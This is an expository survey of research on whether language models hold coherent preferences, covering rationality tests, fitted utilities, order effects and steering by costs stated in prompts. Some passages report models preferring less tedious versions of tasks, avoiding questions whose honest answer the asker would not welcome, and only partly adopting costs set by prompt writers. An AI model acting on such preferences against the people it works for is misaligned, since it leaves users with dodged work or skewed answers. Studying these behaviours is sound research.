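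A log of the model's accept-or-decline decisions is as easy to rationalise as the filter's. But the filter can process only payments, and the model can process any text. An experimenter can ask the model to choose among three payments, to decide whether to buy insurance against fraud, or to assume that fraud now costs the shop nothing. Its answers can contradict each other, so it can fail tests that the filter passes automatically.

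### Budgets and wording

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first such test in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now a very old model. They gave it 100 points to divide between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

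They scored each set of 25 choices by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. The shopper with the contradictory baskets of apples and loaves would score 0.9.

| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
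| GPT, eleven listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves. But the high scores depended on the wording. In the third row, the researchers only changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget the same. People's scores also fell in some of these conditions, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as a 50–50 split.

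*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that tests with two goods and few budgets are less demanding than the tests researchers could now run. It also cites a 2025 study in which telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist, made its choices much less consistent.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of options. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

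P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. The fitted utilities also partly predicted answers in a format that wasn't used to fit them. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

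Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this last result came from the question format, which didn't let the model treat lives equally. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, and it chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

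If GPT-4o had no leaning, its forced answers should have balanced out across the two orders. They didn't, so it seems to have had some leaning, but one too weak to show when a neutral answer was available. Alternatively, its training may have taught it to give the neutral answer to such questions. A neutral option made less difference in the social-bias tests of *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), where adding one rarely shifted the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. Researchers also have to decide how to count neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) leaves "equal" and "depends" out of its rankings and reports their frequency separately.

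Khan and colleagues also tested a task closer to screening payments, in which models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, though not the same three.

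### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's answers to questions about parrots and lives have no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models.

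In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all favoured questions that led to the kind of reflective essay they wrote when free to write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices (r = −0.67). For workplace tasks, however, the link between capability and consistency was weak and not statistically significant after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

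Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, since AI companies have no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before the final stages of training, so they couldn't show where the preferences came from.

### The order of the options

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their average return and its standard deviation. Every model got a perfect score when one portfolio was clearly better, and most rarely made cyclic choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But when the two portfolios were identical, nine models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating both alike, because they favoured one position in the list. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over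 the other.

Models that judge other texts have the same problem. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of texts in both orders. In 908 cases its verdict changed with the order, and in 794 of these it chose whichever text came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even when a model grades a single text against a list of criteria, which is close to what the shop's model does, the order of the criteria and the order of the possible scores both affect the grades.

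Mazeika and colleagues interpret answers like these as expressing indifference. In their view, a model with no preference still has to answer, so it always answers "A". They average over both orders, which turns these answers into an even split, and the utilities they estimate then fit the other choices better.

A shop that uses one prompt doesn't average over the order of the options, so that order can move its threshold. Suppose that, without any order effect, the gap between the logits for "accept" and "decline" is the logarithm of (1 − p)/4p, where p is the probability of fraud. The model then accepts payments below 0.2. Now suppose that whichever word the prompt mentions first gains 1 in its logit. The threshold rises to 0.40 with "accept or decline" and falls to 0.08 with "decline or accept". The implied cost ratios are about 1.5 and 11. Neither ratio reflects the valuation of anyone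 at the shop or, if Mazeika and colleagues are right about order effects, of the model. The log from one prompt would not reveal the problem, because a constant bias looks the same as a different threshold.

### Changing only the stated consequences

An experimenter could test whose valuation the decisions reflect by keeping the payments, warning signs and word order fixed and changing only the costs given in the prompt. In three versions of the prompt, an accepted fraud would cost as much as a lost sale, 4 times as much, and 19 times as much. A model that only matches payments to the list of warning signs would make the same decisions each time. A model that applies the prompt writer's costs would move its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.05. If the model has a valuation of its own, its threshold might move only part of the way.

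Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, ran this experiment on emergency medicine. They used 1,248 versions of doctors' case descriptions and asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and whether to send the patient to hospital. They repeated the decisions with seven different statements of how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. From the probabilities and decisions, they estimated the relative weight each model had in effect given to the two errors.

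GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models did so when allowed to reason. Without reasoning, they hardly responded to the ratios, and GPT-5-mini hardly did either. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models put more weight on missed emergencies than on unnecessary visits. The size of this difference varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model.

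The partial response of the Claude models could mean that a valuation from training influenced their decisions along with the one in the prompt. Difficulty in turning costs into a threshold doesn't seem to be the cause, because stating the threshold directly gave similar results. But the probabilities came from separate conversations, and errors in those probabilities could distort the estimated ratios.

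Other studies have found models harder to steer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on diagnosis and let them defer the decision. All four struggled to adopt costs stated in the prompt, and their descriptions of their own trade-offs didn't match their decisions. The prompt's wording also affects steering. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), raising the stated cost of a missed case moved Llama 3.1 70B in the intended direction in 73% of comparisons with one phrasing and 39% with another.

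A model might also respond to a higher cost of fraud by raising its estimate of how likely fraud is. Its decisions would become stricter, but it would have confused a cost with a probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) checks for this by asking for the probability once on its own and again when the model decides. An experimenter testing the shop's model should do the same, and try several phrasings and both word orders.

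Even if a model follows the stated costs perfectly, we still don't know whether it has preferences of its own. The British loan examiners applied their employer's standard, which tells us little about how they felt about defaults. We would learn more from a prompt in which the writer's aim conflicts with other people's interests. Suppose the writer says that the shop cares only about its own profit, and that the customer's bank now bears all losses from fraud. A model that served only the writer would accept every payment. If the model kept declining likely thefts while reporting the same probabilities as before, it would be applying a standard that the writer didn't supply.

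### What each position says

A behaviourist would look for one utility function that fits the model's choices across all its prompts, counting the stated costs as part of each option's description. The results so far are mixed. Fitted rankings have few cycles, but numerical answers fit together badly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The researchers found large, persistent departures from any single utility function. (The preferences in question were the customer's, so this counts against the models as judges of other people more than as choosers.)

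On the predictive view, the case for a utility function is stronger here than it was for the filter. Someone who knows GPT-5.4's reported probabilities can predict its new threshold after the stated costs change, without seeing any new decisions. Questionnaire answers predict other behaviour less reliably. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, but Wang and colleagues report that using those preferences to get better work out of the models had no reliable effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their play in the final round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves.

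Mentalists can look inside the model for a state that functions as a preference. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues found a good candidate in Gemma 3 27B (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026). They fitted utilities to the model's choices between tasks, then found a direction in its internal activity that predicted the utilities of new tasks (r = 0.87). When they added this direction to the activity for one task's words and subtracted it from the activity for the other's, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%, and a random direction had no effect.

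The payment filter has no comparable state. But what the language model's state favours depends on the prompt. By default, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones, and the order reversed when the prompt told the model to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a further set of preferences shared by all the characters. A mentalist could therefore say that the model has real preferences and that the prompt largely determines them. Researchers would still need to check whether the same state is active when the model screens payments, because a one-word classification might not involve it.

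On the makers' view, the prompt writer joins the people who trained the model. Either can supply the valuation. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both targets. The difficulty for this view is what happens when the prompt is silent. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's default attitude with the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

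where μ is a portfolio's average return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. Their estimates of β run from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. At 0.003 the risky portfolio is better, by 7.9 to 4.6, and at 0.011 the safe one is, by 3.6 to −3.1. An investor who said nothing about risk would get a different portfolio depending on the model, and there is no evidence that anyone at either company chose the number responsible.
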